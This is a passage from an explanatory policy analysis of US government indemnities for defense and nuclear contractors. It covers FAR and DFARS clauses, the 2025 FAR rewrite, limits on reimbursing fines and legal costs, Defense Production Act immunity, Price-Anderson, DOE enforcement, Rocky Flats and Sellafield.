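The fixed-price clause for the research statute, *252.235-7000 Indemnification Under 10 U.S.C. 3861* (2022), is stricter. It comes from DFARS, the Pentagon's supplement to the FAR, and excludes any loss that results from willful misconduct or lack of good faith by senior managers, whom it defines in nearly the same way.

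| Cause of the accident | Standard clause under Public Law 85-804 | Research and development clause |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence at any level | Covers all three kinds of loss | Covers all three kinds of loss |
| Willful misconduct by a junior employee | Covers all three kinds of loss | Covers all three kinds of loss |
| Willful misconduct by a principal official | Still covers third-party claims | Covers nothing |

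The research clause also requires the contractor to buy whatever insurance the contracting officer demands, to the extent it is available. If this costs more than the contractor's existing insurance, the government generally pays the difference. The government owes nothing for losses that the required insurance could have covered.

So the rules are stricter for experiments than for production, even though both can cause the same explosion. The Navy has since added a broader misconduct exclusion to some of its Public Law 85-804 contracts. But under either standard clause, ordinary carelessness costs the contractor little more than its deductible and lost profits, and a contractor can be extremely careless without any senior manager acting in bad faith.

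### What the 2025 rewrite removed

Until 2025, the FAR barred agencies from using Public Law 85-804 in a way that "encourages carelessness and laxity" among people working on defense. In late July 2025, the FAR Council, which writes the regulation, released a new version of Part 50 as part of a general overhaul. According to *FAR Revisions for Extraordinary Contractual Actions and the SAFETY Act*, a summary by the law firm Schwabe, the council described the new version as mainly a plain-language rewrite that removed more than 500 words.

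*FAR Overhaul*, the new text, removed the ban on encouraging carelessness. The old text also told officials to use the authority with "care, restraint, and exercise of sound judgment," but the new one keeps only the requirement of sound judgment.

The new text also reduces what an agency head must record when approving an indemnity. Previously, the official had to sign a memorandum stating the indemnity's actual or estimated potential cost and the circumstances that justified it. Now the official only has to sign and date a memorandum, though the contract must still include a brief justification.

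The change probably has little practical effect. The ban on encouraging carelessness applied to officials and was not a term of the contract, so a contractor did not lose its indemnity by being careless. But the ban gave cautious officials a reason to refuse a request or to demand better safety measures first. Officials must still obtain the statement on safety compliance, follow nearly the same request procedure and use the same standard clause.

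The change is also not yet permanent. The published regulation still contained the old text in March 2026, but agencies can use the new text if they have formal permission to deviate from the regulation. George Mason University's *FAROut August 11, 2025* (2025) reported that on July 30, 2025, the General Services Administration had directed its staff to do so. Nearly all federal agencies have adopted the overhaul through such deviations, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). By September 18, 2026, the council had begun eight of the 12 rulemakings needed to make the overhaul permanent. Part 50 was not in the September round or in the June round described in Hogan Lovells' *FAR Council releases multiple RFO proposed rules*.

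### 348 requests and no payments

Requests for indemnities are rare. GAO's March 2024 audit covered 348 requests over 15 years. The Navy reported 281 of them, but it took more than 3.6 million contract actions in the same period. The Defense Logistics Agency reported 30, the Air Force 25 and the Missile Defense Agency 12.

The agencies approved at least 328 of these requests, and four were still pending in September 2023. The Navy could not give outcomes for 15 others or confirm whether it had denied one more. LaPlante's report, which covered a shorter period and included some airline contracts that GAO left out, found that agencies had approved 59 of the 63 requests they had finished processing. Contractors can revise a weak request, as they did after the Navy's refusals, or never submit it, so these high approval rates do not prove that officials approve whatever they receive.

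The lack of payments in those 15 years is reassuring for taxpayers but is weak evidence of whether indemnified contractors were careful. A contractor with the 0.2% yearly risk from the worked example would have a 97% chance of going 15 years without an accident, and halving the risk would raise that only to about 98.5%. A lack of payments across many contractors would be stronger evidence, but the records do not show how many contracts contain an indemnity, and one annual approval by the Navy can cover several.

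The data are also incomplete. The Air Force could provide figures only from 2014 onward, some of the Navy's records for 2008 were missing, and only the Navy could count requests on classified contracts. Officials told GAO they did not need standardized records because requests were rare and nobody used the data.

The government's total exposure is unknown because no ceiling is required on each indemnity, and Congress repealed its annual reporting requirement in 1998. LSU Law Center's *Executive Order 10789* (1958), a copy of the order with later amendments, still includes a duty to report to Congress by March 15 each year, but Pentagon officials told GAO that they no longer compile the report. Agencies generally have to disclose such a liability in federal accounts only once there is a reasonable possibility that a loss has already occurred, so an indemnity for a missile that has not exploded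 need not appear there.

### Why insurers avoid classified work

Insurance policies for defense contractors usually do not explicitly include or exclude classified work, but insurers told GAO that secrecy would keep them from assessing the risk or settling a claim. Insurers could seek security clearances, but most are multinational and generally not interested. One large contractor got more than half of its coverage from foreign insurers.

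Contractors worry that the Pentagon might refuse to indemnify classified work even when they cannot insure it. They told GAO that nothing requires the Pentagon to consider the lack of insurance. This seems overstated, because approving officials under Public Law 85-804 must consider whether private insurance is available. They can still refuse, however. A refusal hurts contractors more under fixed-price contracts, which the Pentagon has been using more often.

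How often this happens is unclear. LaPlante's review found no requests between October 2018 and April 2022 that relied on the work being classified. The Navy, however, told GAO that 42 of its requests over the longer period were themselves classified. Navy officials added that requests on classified contracts may not go through the normal review. Some secret programs may therefore get an indemnity without an insurer or the usual officials examining the risk.

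## Can the government pay a contractor's fines?

Under the standard US indemnity, a contractor pays little in damages for ordinary carelessness, so fines are one of the few financial threats it still faces. A government could remove this threat by indemnifying the contractor against fines, reimbursing them as a cost of the work, or passing a law that stops anyone from imposing them. In the United States, the standard indemnity probably does not cover fines, and the reimbursement rules forbid paying them unless the contractor was following the government's terms or instructions. But a company that obeys certain defense orders may be immune from penalties.

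### What the indemnity clause leaves open

The Federal Acquisition Regulation's standard clause does not list fines among the losses it covers, but it does not expressly exclude them. It probably does not cover a fine for breaking a safety rule, because such a fine is not a claim for injury or property damage, and a regulator can often impose it even if nobody was hurt.

This leaves room for argument when a state wants both a penalty and compensation. Suppose an indemnified explosion pollutes state land, and the state demands a $10 million penalty and $40 million to restore it. The restoration money is plausibly a claim for property damage, which the federal government would have to cover. The contractor would prefer to settle for a $2 million penalty and $48 million of restoration, and the state might not object, because it collects $50 million either way. The federal government can prevent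 this by taking control of the settlement talks or refusing to pay the inflated amount.

The contractor's legal costs raise a similar problem. The clause covers the cost of fighting or settling outsiders' claims for injury and property damage, but probably not the cost of fighting a regulator over the same accident. The same lawyers may well work on both cases.

An agency could also try to use Public Law 85-804 to write a clause that expressly covers fines. It would have to argue that reimbursing a contractor for fines helps the national defense. That argument seems weak, though a contractor might refuse the work without such a clause.

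### Fines as a cost of the work

Cost-reimbursement contracts are a more obvious way for taxpayers to end up paying a contractor's fine, because the government already pays the contractor's allowable expenses. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Fines, penalties, and mischarging costs* makes fines for breaking federal, state, local or foreign law unallowable, unless they result from complying with specific terms of the contract or with written instructions from the contracting officer.

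The 2025 overhaul dropped the ban on encouraging carelessness, but the new cost rules in the Department of Energy's *RFO Part 31 Model Text* (2025) still include a section on fines and penalties. The FAR Council could not have abolished the bar on paying contractors' fines on its own, because Congress put it in statute. The U.S. Code applies the bar to defense contracts, and the U.S. Code (2010) applies it to civilian agencies' contracts.

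Suppose a contractor's whole business is one government contract, and a state fines it $10 million for breaking safety rules. Under a fixed-price contract, the price stays the same and the $10 million comes out of the contractor's profit. The contractor may have raised its bid to cover this risk, by $500,000 a year if it expected a 5% chance of such a fine each year. But once the price is set, avoiding the fine still saves the contractor $10 million, so it has a reason to be careful. A safer competitor could also bid less, unless the contractor is the only supplier.

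Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the contractor must also pay the $10 million itself. If it hides the fine in its overhead and the auditors find it, the government refuses to reimburse it and imposes a penalty of the same amount, plus interest on any overpayment, under the U.S. Code. The contractor's total is then at least $20 million. If the government had already ruled this cost unallowable for the contractor, the penalty doubles, raising the total to $30 million. The government waives the penalty if the contractor withdraws the claim before the audit formally begins, or shows that it included the cost by accident despite good controls. A contractor that knowingly claims a forbidden cost faces separate penalties under the U.S. Code's *Penalties for submission of cost known as not allowable* (2021).

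The result changes if the government told the contractor to do what the state punished. If the contracting officer instructs the contractor in writing to keep burning waste explosives after its state permit expires, and the state imposes the $10 million fine for this, the contractor can charge the fine to the government. An instruction over the phone would not be enough. The exception also should not apply if the officer only insisted on a delivery date and the contractor burned the waste to save time, because the contractor could have met the date without breaking the law.

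Even a written instruction might not be enough, because the statute refers to specific written instructions "authorizing in advance such payments." The regulation omits those words. On a strict reading of the statute, the officer must approve payment of the fine in advance as well as order the conduct that leads to it. A cautious contractor would ask for a letter that does both. Under a fixed-price contract, the exception does not by itself get the contractor paid. The contractor would have to argue that the instruction changed the work and so justified a higher price.

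The Pentagon's auditors, the Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA), seem to read the rule more generously than it is written. DCAA's *Fines, Penalties & Mischarging Costs* says that whether a fine is allowable usually depends on whether the contractor was trying in good faith to obey the law. The regulation has no exception for good faith, so a contractor that broke the law by honest mistake should still pay its own fine. The guidance also says that, under this rule, contractors can never pass on charges the State Department imposes for breaking arms-export rules.

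### Who pays the lawyers

Fighting a fine can cost more than the fine. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Costs related to legal and other proceedings* therefore also bars reimbursement of legal costs when a government brings a case over a violation of law and the case ends in a conviction or a monetary penalty. These include the costs of in-house staff and outside lawyers, starting with the investigation. If the contractor wins, it can recover up to 80% of its reasonable legal costs.

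Suppose the contractor in the example spends $3 million on its defense.

| Contract and outcome | Fine the contractor bears | Legal costs it bears |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed price, contractor loses | $10 million | $3 million |
| Fixed price, contractor wins | None | $3 million |
| Cost reimbursement, contractor loses | $10 million | $3 million |
| Cost reimbursement, contractor wins | None | At least $600,000 |
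| Cost reimbursement, contractor loses but was following written instructions | None | Up to $3 million, depending on the contracting officer |

Losing costs the fixed-price contractor $10 million more than winning, and the cost-reimbursement contractor up to $12.4 million more. The legal-costs rule therefore makes the fine a slightly stronger deterrent under a cost-reimbursement contract.

The rule generally treats a settlement as a loss if the case could have ended in a penalty. Otherwise, a contractor could avoid the rule by settling just before judgment. But when the federal government brought the case, it can agree in the settlement to allow up to 80% of the legal costs. For a state, local or foreign case, the contracting officer can allow the costs if a specific contract term or written direction led to them.

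A contractor's legal bill can be much larger than its fine, as it was in *Southwest Marine, Inc. v. United States* (2008). The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued Southwest Marine, a San Diego shipyard, for breaking the Clean Water Act. The trial court imposed a $799,000 penalty but let the company offset it with the cost of improving its stormwater system, and the company spent enough on the improvements to owe the Treasury nothing. Its legal bill was $2,761,509, most of it for the environmental group's lawyers. The company included the bill in its overhead and charged part of it to the Navy.

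The regulation bars reimbursement of legal costs for cases that governments bring. A private group had brought this one, but the appeals court applied the same principle because a citizen who enforces the Clean Water Act acts on the public's behalf and any penalty goes to the Treasury. The court also noted that Congress had tightened the law in 1988 because the government was sometimes paying for both the prosecution and the defense.

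The legal bill was about three and a half times the penalty, so a rule that barred the government only from reimbursing fines would still have let it pay most of the cost of losing the case. Letting a company spend its penalty on improvements may also weaken the rule, because contractors can often bill ordinary plant improvements to their government contracts.

The courts have taken a similar approach to some private suits. Tecom, a contractor, asked the government to pay for defending and settling an employee's discrimination case, arguing that winning at trial would have cost more than settling. The government refused, and the dispute reached the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for most federal contract disputes. In 2009 the court held that Tecom could recover the money only if the employee had very little likelihood of winning.

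### Payments that punish but are not fines

A payment can be meant to change a company's behavior without counting as a fine. In the late 1980s, about 2,000 workers claimed that noise at Ingalls Shipbuilding, a Navy shipbuilder, had damaged their hearing. Ingalls did not pay them on time or properly contest each claim, so it owed successful claimants an extra 10% on the late payments. It charged this extra compensation, about $190,600 in total, to 66 Navy contracts.

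The Navy treated the extra 10% owed to workers for late payment as a penalty. In *Ingalls Shipbuilding, Inc. v. Dalton* (Lourie, 1997), the court decided that it was not a penalty and reversed the ruling against the company. The money went to the workers and partly made up for the delay. But it was also meant to make employers pay promptly, and an employer has much less reason to pay on time if it can pass the charge on to the Navy.

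DCAA drew a general test from this case. Punitive damages count as a penalty only if they depend on the company's conduct rather than the harm it did, go to the state rather than the victim, and arise under a law meant to address harm to the public. They usually go to the victim, so the ban on reimbursing fines usually does not apply to them.

This may be a bigger gap than the exception for government instructions, because a jury can award punitive damages far larger than the fine a regulator would impose. The government can still refuse to pay if the cost is unreasonable, and DCAA also tells auditors that an award expressly labeled as punitive can be similar enough to a penalty to disallow. That guidance is hard to reconcile with DCAA's own test, so a contractor facing a large punitive award would have good reason to challenge a refusal in court.

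### Immunity for obeying a defense order

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President require companies to accept government orders and fill them before others. Under Section 707 of the Act, as printed in the U.S. Code, nobody can be held liable for "damages or penalties" for an act or failure to act that results "directly or indirectly" from complying with a rule, regulation or order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid.

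Section 707 works as an immunity rather than an indemnity. If a federal order required a plant to operate in a way that state law forbade, the state could not collect its $10 million fine, and the federal government would not have to pay it either. Anyone the plant injured by obeying the order might also get nothing, because the section covers damages as well as penalties.

The typical dispute involves customers whose orders were delayed. Eastern Air Lines sued McDonnell Douglas over jets that arrived late because military orders for the Vietnam War had taken priority. In 1976 a federal appeals court accepted that the Act could excuse such delays, even when officials had asked for priority informally.

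In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), companies that had made the herbicide Agent Orange for the military wanted the government to repay what they had spent settling with Vietnam veterans. The Supreme Court held that section 707 provides "immunity, not indemnity." At most, the section gave the companies a defense against the veterans. The government had argued that it didn't give them even that, because the section protects companies only from customers whose orders they delay. The Court did not decide this point.

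Neither case involved a regulator's fine, so they do not settle how far the word "penalties" protects a contractor. Suppose the government orders a munitions plant to deliver early, and the plant skips safety checks to meet the date. The contractor could argue that its violation resulted "indirectly" from the order. A court should probably reject that argument if the plant could have obeyed both the order and the safety rules, but the contractor would have a much stronger case if no plant could have met the date safely.

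Congress last amended section 707 in 1952, when it removed the word "his" before "compliance." Presumably, a company can therefore use the defense when one of its suppliers, rather than the company itself, was obeying an order. Two sets of federal regulations, one of them for energy supplies, repeat the protection and extend it to compliance with an "official action" (Code of Federal Regulations, *Protection against claims*, 1984; eCFR, the online edition).

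Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it, but section 707 does not, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). Those expiring parts lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending. Congress then extended them, most recently to September 30, 2026. In October 2026, President Trump used section 303, which funds production, to support oil refining, according to Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026), so the administration was treating at least that power as still in force. If the power to issue priority orders lapsed, section 707 would still protect a company that had obeyed an earlier order, but the government could not issue new ones.

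A bill in Congress would make such orders rarer, giving contractors fewer chances to claim the immunity. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the bill, which would renew the Act until 2031 but allow priority orders only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A House committee approved it 41-0 in April 2026, though nobody had introduced a Senate version by mid-August.

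### Must the offender pay?

The case against covering fines is that whoever broke the law should bear the punishment. The argument is partly moral, since a company has not really been punished if someone else pays its fine. It is also practical. In the earlier worked example, a fine above $240 million would lead the fully indemnified firm to take the precaution, but no fine would be large enough to do so if the government repaid it.

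English courts have applied this principle quite broadly. In *Safeway Stores v Twigger* (2010), a supermarket company tried to recover a competition fine from the directors and employees it blamed for the violation. The Court of Appeal refused because the law made the company itself liable. But judges have been more sympathetic to people who broke a law through no fault of their own.

Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, has a firmer rule that forbids the firms it regulates from buying or claiming on insurance that would cover its fines. They can still insure the cost of defending themselves. The American reimbursement rules are stricter about defense costs, since a contractor that ends up with a penalty usually has to pay its own lawyers too. But the British rule concerns private insurance, while the American rules limit what the government can pay as a customer.

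Arguably, a contractor should not have to pay for obeying its customer. If the Army orders a plant to keep burning waste without a permit, fining the contractor does little to improve the Army's decisions. Repaying the contractor puts the cost on the agency that could have avoided the violation. The exception for written instructions is therefore compatible with deterrence, at least when the agency made the decision and understood the risk.

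The reply is weaker when the contractor knows more than the official. An engineer may realize that an instruction is dangerous, but the company has less reason to object once it has a letter protecting it from the fine. Neither the regulation nor the statute requires the contractor to have warned the government first. This could be a serious weakness when the technology is new, because the supplier usually understands the product much better than the customer does.

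### When one public body repays another's fine

If a federal regulator fined a contractor $10 million and the Army reimbursed the contractor, the money would go from the Army to the contractor and then to the Treasury. Neither the contractor nor the federal government as a whole would lose anything. The Army program would have $10 million less to spend, which might make its managers more careful about the instructions they give. But the official who signed the instruction would not pay personally, and Congress might replace the money.

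If the federal government covers a state fine, federal taxpayers pay the state because a contractor broke its law. A state that expected this might impose larger fines, since most of the money would come from people in other states. The federal government would then have a reason to give clearer instructions, or to block the fine with an order under the Defense Production Act. Blocking the fine would save federal money, but the state would lose its means of deterring the violation.

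The reimbursement rules treat foreign fines like state fines, so a contractor that breaks another country's law must normally pay the fine itself. But if it was following written instructions from the US government, US taxpayers could end up paying the fine to a foreign government. Section 707 would be much less useful against foreign fines, because a foreign court has no duty to apply an American immunity.

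## What happened when nuclear contractors were indemnified?

The rule against reimbursing fines matters most when the government already covers a contractor's other liabilities. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 provides that cover to the companies and universities that run the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons plants and laboratories. The Act also applies to commercial power stations, but their owners must buy insurance and help pay for one another's accidents. Because these owners bear costs that the Department's contractors do not, it makes sense to judge the two groups' records separately.

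### Power stations and the shared pool

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), limits on liability were crucial to starting the commercial nuclear industry. Each plant site must have the maximum liability insurance available on the market, currently $500 million. If damage from an accident exceeds that amount, the owners of all large reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor plus a possible 5% surcharge. With 95 reactors in the pool, the insurance and these payments together provide up to about $16.3 billion per accident.

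That figure is also the legal ceiling on what the industry can owe. If damages exceeded it, Congress would decide whether to compensate victims and where to find the money. The U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* lets Congress raise the money from reactor owners but does not require it to. In 2024 Congress extended the scheme by 40 years, so reactors licensed up to the end of 2065 can join.

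Large reactors therefore have a liability cap, but the government has not promised to pay for their accidents. It does indemnify reactors below 100 megawatts of electrical capacity. These reactors stay out of the pool and need at most $74 million of insurance, and the government covers further damage up to a total of $560 million. The standard fee for this indemnity depends on a reactor's power, not its safety. It is $30 a year per megawatt of thermal capacity, or $7,500 for a reactor with a thermal capacity of 250 megawatts.

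Suppose an accident at a large reactor does $10 billion of damage to the public. The plant's insurers pay $500 million, and the pool pays $9.5 billion, or $100 million per reactor. The owner of the failed reactor pays $100 million for it, the same as the owner of any other reactor in the pool. That is 1% of the damage, far below the 60% share needed in the earlier worked example.

The pool gives owners a reason to worry about the worst-run plant in the country, because they would help pay for an accident there. They have a far stronger incentive to prevent a meltdown at their own plant, because it would destroy the reactor and the public-liability scheme would not replace it. In 1979 the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania ruined a reactor that had been in commercial service for about three months, while payments to the public came to only about $71 million. Owners therefore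 have a private reason to take precautions that also protect the neighbors, even though the law caps what they owe outsiders.

No American reactor accident has cost the public more than the first layer of insurance could pay. As with the defense indemnities, this is weak evidence about how careful the owners were. Suppose each of the 95 reactors had a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of an accident that exceeded that layer. The industry would have a 68% chance of going 40 years without one. If careless owners doubled the risk, the chance would still be 47%.

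The damage could also be much larger than the pool. The Congressional Research Service puts the public damage from the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, at more than $90 billion. It calculates that the industry's liability for a similar American accident would be limited to $47.8 billion.

### The government's own contractors

The Department of Energy (DOE) indemnifies its contractors directly, on even more generous terms than the standard defense indemnity. According to the DOE's *Extraordinary Contractual Actions and the Safety Act*, contractors pay no fee. They are normally neither required nor allowed to buy nuclear liability insurance, so there is usually no deductible. The government covers up to $16.6 billion per accident in the United States, and the law caps the contractor's liability at the same amount.

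The indemnity applies even if the contractor caused the accident through gross negligence or willful misconduct, according to the Department of Energy's *Price-Anderson Act Report to Congress* (2023). It also protects anyone else who might be liable, including people with no contract. A 1957 Senate report gave the example of an airline whose badly maintained plane crashes into a reactor.

Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's standard defense clause, a contractor at least loses protection for its own property if a senior manager commits willful misconduct. A DOE contractor has less property to lose, because the government owns most of the plants. Its position is very close to that of the firm with a full, free indemnity in the worked example.

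The Department of Energy (DOE) avoids private insurance because of its cost. In the late 1990s, the only American insurer of nuclear hazards told DOE that it might offer up to $200 million of cover per facility for $500,000 to $2 million a year. DOE's *Report to Congress on the Price-Anderson Act* estimated that reimbursing these premiums for about 60 main contractors would cost $30 million to $120 million a year, for roughly 2% of the protection that the indemnity already gave. The cost argument is fair, but DOE also gave up outside inspection by insuring itself. The insurer had said that before offering cover, it would need a careful engineering evaluation of each facility and DOE's agreement to carry out the resulting recommendations.

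The government has paid claims under this indemnity. Neighbors of a uranium plant at Fernald, Ohio, sued its operator in 1985 over emotional distress and lost property value. In 1989 the parties held a summary jury trial, a short practice trial meant to help them settle. The jury awarded $136 million: $80 million for medical monitoring, $55 million in punitive damages and $1 million for lost property value. The parties settled for $78 million, which DOE paid. DOE later paid another $20 million to settle a suit by workers and frequent visitors.

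For accidents since August 1988, the Act has barred courts from awarding punitive damages against anyone whose liability the government must cover. This stops taxpayers from paying a punishment meant for a contractor, but it does nothing to restore deterrence. Congress could instead have let courts award the damages and required contractors to pay them out of their own funds.

Abolishing the indemnity might not have restored deterrence. DOE told Congress that without the indemnity, it would still expect to reimburse contractors for nuclear claims, much as it already did for other accidents. A contractor whose only customer reimburses its costs may be careless because of the reimbursement rather than the indemnity, so the Fernald payments cannot show how much the indemnity itself mattered.

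### The bargain of 1988

Congress renewed the Act in 1988, after Three Mile Island and the 1986 Chernobyl disaster had made people more worried about radiation and its costs. It raised DOE's indemnity from $500 million to $9.43 billion and required the department to include it in every contract that involved nuclear risk. According to the GAO report *DOE's Nuclear Safety Enforcement Program Should Be Strengthened* (1999), DOE gained in exchange the power to fine the contractors it indemnified, along with their subcontractors and suppliers. The maximum fine was $100,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counted separately.

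Congress also made individuals criminally liable. A director, officer or employee of an indemnified contractor can go to prison for knowingly and willfully breaking a nuclear safety rule, when the violation caused a nuclear accident or would have caused one if undetected. Employers cannot easily remove this threat, because they cannot take on an employee's prison sentence. But prosecutors must prove that the person knew about the violation, and much dangerous work results from inattention.

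The fining procedure depends heavily on contractors reporting their own violations. They can log these in a tracking system run by DOE, whose enforcement office investigates the most serious ones. If the office thinks a fine may be justified, it normally meets with the contractor before issuing a preliminary notice. The contractor then has 30 days to reply. After a final notice, the contractor can pay, ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge or go to court.

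The eCFR's *Procedural Rules for DOE Nuclear Activities* (1993) sorts violations into three levels of severity. The base fine is 100% of the maximum for a violation that harmed people or was likely to, 50% for significant carelessness and 10% for less serious problems. Prompt reporting and thorough correction can each reduce the base fine by up to half.

Suppose a contractor discovers that its crews have been skipping radiation checks, and DOE treats this as significant carelessness. The base fine is now about $131,000, but the contractor may pay nothing if it reports the problem at once and fixes it well. This leniency weakens deterrence somewhat in exchange for information, which is probably worthwhile where inspectors would otherwise miss most violations. It works only if contractors expect to pay much more when DOE finds the problem first.

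Some of DOE's rules on fines are better designed than the standard defense indemnity, under which a contractor keeps its full protection if its senior managers knew nothing. DOE can raise a fine because a senior manager was involved, but it will not lower one just because managers stayed out of the matter, since that would reward them for not looking. DOE does not accept a shortage of funds as an excuse. A contractor that cannot afford to comply must get an exemption or work with DOE to change or stop the activity. However, DOE may reduce or drop the fine if its own staff ordered the conduct in writing.

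The maximum fine for DOE's contractors has risen with inflation to $262,614 per violation per day. It stayed there in 2026 because a government shutdown left officials without the October 2025 price data they needed to adjust it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates commercial reactors, can fine their owners up to $372,240 per violation per day (NRC, 2026). That maximum is 42% higher, even though reactor owners have much more of their own money at risk in an accident than DOE's contractors do.

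In the worked example, DOE's maximum fine for a single violation would not deter the contractor if inspectors caught the omission in only a quarter of the years it happened. The firm saved $60 million a year by skipping the precaution, so the fine would have to exceed $240 million. A violation that lasted all year could bring a fine of at most $95.9 million, even if DOE charged for every day. To deter the contractor, DOE would have to penalize several violations at once or detect omissions much more often.

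### Small fines and large fees

DOE did not start fining contractors until 1996, eight years after Congress gave it the power. It had decided to turn its internal safety orders into enforceable rules first, and by 1999 it had done so in only two of the 11 areas it had planned: quality assurance and workers' exposure to radiation. The rules did not cover maintenance, operating procedures or the certification of key staff, so DOE could fine a contractor for neglecting these only if the contractor also broke one of the two rules.

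From 1996 through 1998, DOE took 33 enforcement actions and imposed a little over $1.8 million in fines. By GAO's figures, DOE's major contractors could earn nearly $400 million in fees in fiscal year 1999, on top of reimbursement of their costs. Three years of fines therefore came to less than half of 1% of one year's available fees.

| Contractor and site | Largest fine, 1996–1998 | Fee available, fiscal 1999 | Fine as a share of fee |
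|---|---|---|---|
| Fluor Daniel, Hanford | $140,625 | $45.8 million | 0.3% |
| Lockheed Martin, Idaho | $125,000 | $40.2 million | 0.3% |
| University of California, Los Alamos | $112,500 (exempt) | $8.0 million | 1.4% |
| University of California, Livermore | $159,375 (exempt) | $6.4 million | 2.5% |

The Hanford fine followed repeated breaches of procedures meant to prevent an uncontrolled nuclear reaction, and violations connected with an explosion at a plutonium facility in May 1997. At the Idaho site, Lockheed Martin paid a $55,000 fine after staff disabled a system that would shut down a reactor in an earthquake and falsified records of safety work. The fine was about 0.1% of the fee available at the site.

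DOE could have made the fee a much stronger incentive by withholding part of it for poor safety, but it rarely used this power well. In fiscal year 1998, the University of California received 96% of its $6.4 million fee for running the Livermore laboratory, although DOE had issued $313,125 in fines against it for safety violations. Under the following year's agreement, the worst possible safety performance would have reduced the fee by only $252,000.

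At Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, radioactive tritium leaked into an aquifer that supplied drinking water. DOE had consistently rated the contractor's safety work as good or excellent, and only 7.5% of the evaluation criteria in its 1996 contract concerned safety and health. DOE eventually ended the contract. Dismissal was therefore a real threat, but the contractor had little warning of it from its ratings.

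GAO nevertheless thought the fines were useful. The enforcement office was more independent than the local officials who negotiated contracts. It published its findings and checked that contractors had fixed the problems. A small fine may influence a company by embarrassing it or forcing its managers to explain themselves. But GAO did not measure whether accidents or radiation exposures fell as a result.

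In 1999 DOE adopted a rule that put more of a contractor's fee at risk for poor safety performance, and the Secretary of Energy called for putting the whole fee at risk. Losing the whole fee would have cost the Hanford contractor more than 300 times its largest fine. GAO doubted that officials would be willing to impose such a loss, given how generously they had paid contractors with serious safety problems.

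### The laboratories that did not have to pay

A third of the fines from these years, about $605,000, went unpaid because the contractors were exempt. The 1988 law exempted seven named contractors at research laboratories, including the University of California and Princeton, from fines, though DOE could still cite them. In 1993 DOE extended the exemption to all nonprofit educational institutions.

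When Congress created the exemption, these contractors were reimbursed for their costs but earned no fee. Congress worried that universities would give up the work if they had to pay fines out of their own assets. By 1999, all but one of the contractors running DOE facilities could earn a fee. DOE still wanted to extend the exemption to every nonprofit contractor, arguing that contract terms were a better way to hold them accountable.

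GAO replied that DOE could limit any fine to the contractor's fee, which would protect the university's other assets, and that other regulators already fined the same institutions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had fined Princeton $2,000 in 1985 for exposing an employee to too much radiation, and Princeton was still running a DOE laboratory in 1999. The fine was tiny, but the fact that Princeton stayed suggests that universities would not abandon nuclear research over the possibility of being fined.

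Congress adopted much the same solution in 2005. For contracts signed since August 8 of that year, nonprofit contractors must pay their fines each year up to the total fees DOE pays them that year. This works reasonably well for a laboratory with a fee of several million dollars, but not for one with little or no fee. In fiscal year 1999, Princeton could earn a fee of only $10,000 for running its plasma physics laboratory, and Stanford had chosen a contract with no fee at all. Under the 2005 rule, a contractor on Princeton's terms would risk at most $10,000 a year, and one on Stanford's terms would still be exempt in practice.

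### Rocky Flats

The Rocky Flats plant near Denver made the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons. Dow Chemical ran it for the government until 1975, and Rockwell International then ran it until the end of 1989. On June 6, 1989, the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the plant to look for evidence of environmental crimes. Rockwell sued the government that September, arguing that it could not carry out its contract without breaking waste laws. DOE replaced Rockwell with another contractor at the start of 1990.

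In March 1992 Rockwell pleaded guilty to ten crimes involving hazardous waste and water pollution, and agreed to pay an $18.5 million fine out of its own funds. Prosecutors did not charge any individuals, although members of the grand jury had wanted to. In 1999 a jury found that Rockwell had made false claims about its environmental work to obtain some of its performance bonuses at the plant, and the court tripled the damages to about $4.2 million.

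The civil claims were much larger. In 1990 neighbors sued Dow and Rockwell, arguing that plutonium from the plant had contaminated their land and lowered its value. A jury awarded them about $554 million in 2006, including some $200 million in punitive damages. The 1988 ban on punitive damages didn't apply because the contamination predated it. An appeals court overturned the award in 2010 but revived the case in 2015, and the companies settled for $375 million in 2016.

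DOE approved the settlement under its indemnity, which covered the payments to the neighbors and the cost of defending the case. Rockwell's share of the settlement was about $244 million, or 13 times its criminal fine. The fine was far larger than any penalty DOE imposed in the first years of its own program, yet the government still bore most of the financial consequences of running the plant badly.

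The case is consistent with the claim that the indemnity made Rockwell careless, but doesn't prove it. DOE owned the plant, pressed for production and supervised the work, and it reimbursed Rockwell's costs whether or not an accident occurred. Secrecy also kept outside regulators away for many years.

The threat of having to pay the neighbors might not have changed anyone's behavior either. The lawsuit took 26 years to settle. By then Boeing had bought Rockwell's defense business, so without an indemnity Boeing would have had to pay, long after the responsible managers had gone. Criminal investigators, by contrast, obtained a guilty plea less than three years after the raid.

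DOE narrowed what it would reimburse during the 1990s. Its older contracts could cover even payments for breaking the law. GAO found, for example, that the University of California paid the state more than $88,000 over hazardous-waste violations at two laboratories between 1989 and 1993, and that DOE reimbursed it. In 1991 DOE began making for-profit contractors responsible for some avoidable costs, including fines, up to a limit based on their fees. By 1999 it would also refuse to reimburse non-nuclear damage claims that resulted from managers' willful misconduct, bad faith or failure to use prudent business judgment.

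The addition of the business-judgment test matters because a contractor can fail it even if no manager acted in bad faith. But the test does not apply to nuclear claims, which DOE must still cover under the Price-Anderson Act. If the contamination at Rocky Flats happened today, the contractor would probably pay more of the cost of ordinary pollution but still pay none of the neighbors' claims for plutonium on their land.

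### Sellafield

Britain offered a similar indemnity when it brought private managers to Sellafield, a large site in northwest England that stores and processes nuclear waste. In November 2008 a consortium called Nuclear Management Partners took over the company that runs the site for the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, a public body. British law already made that company liable for nuclear damage, up to £140 million. The government also promised to protect the consortium against nuclear claims not covered by this law, because it believed no suitable company would take the job otherwise.

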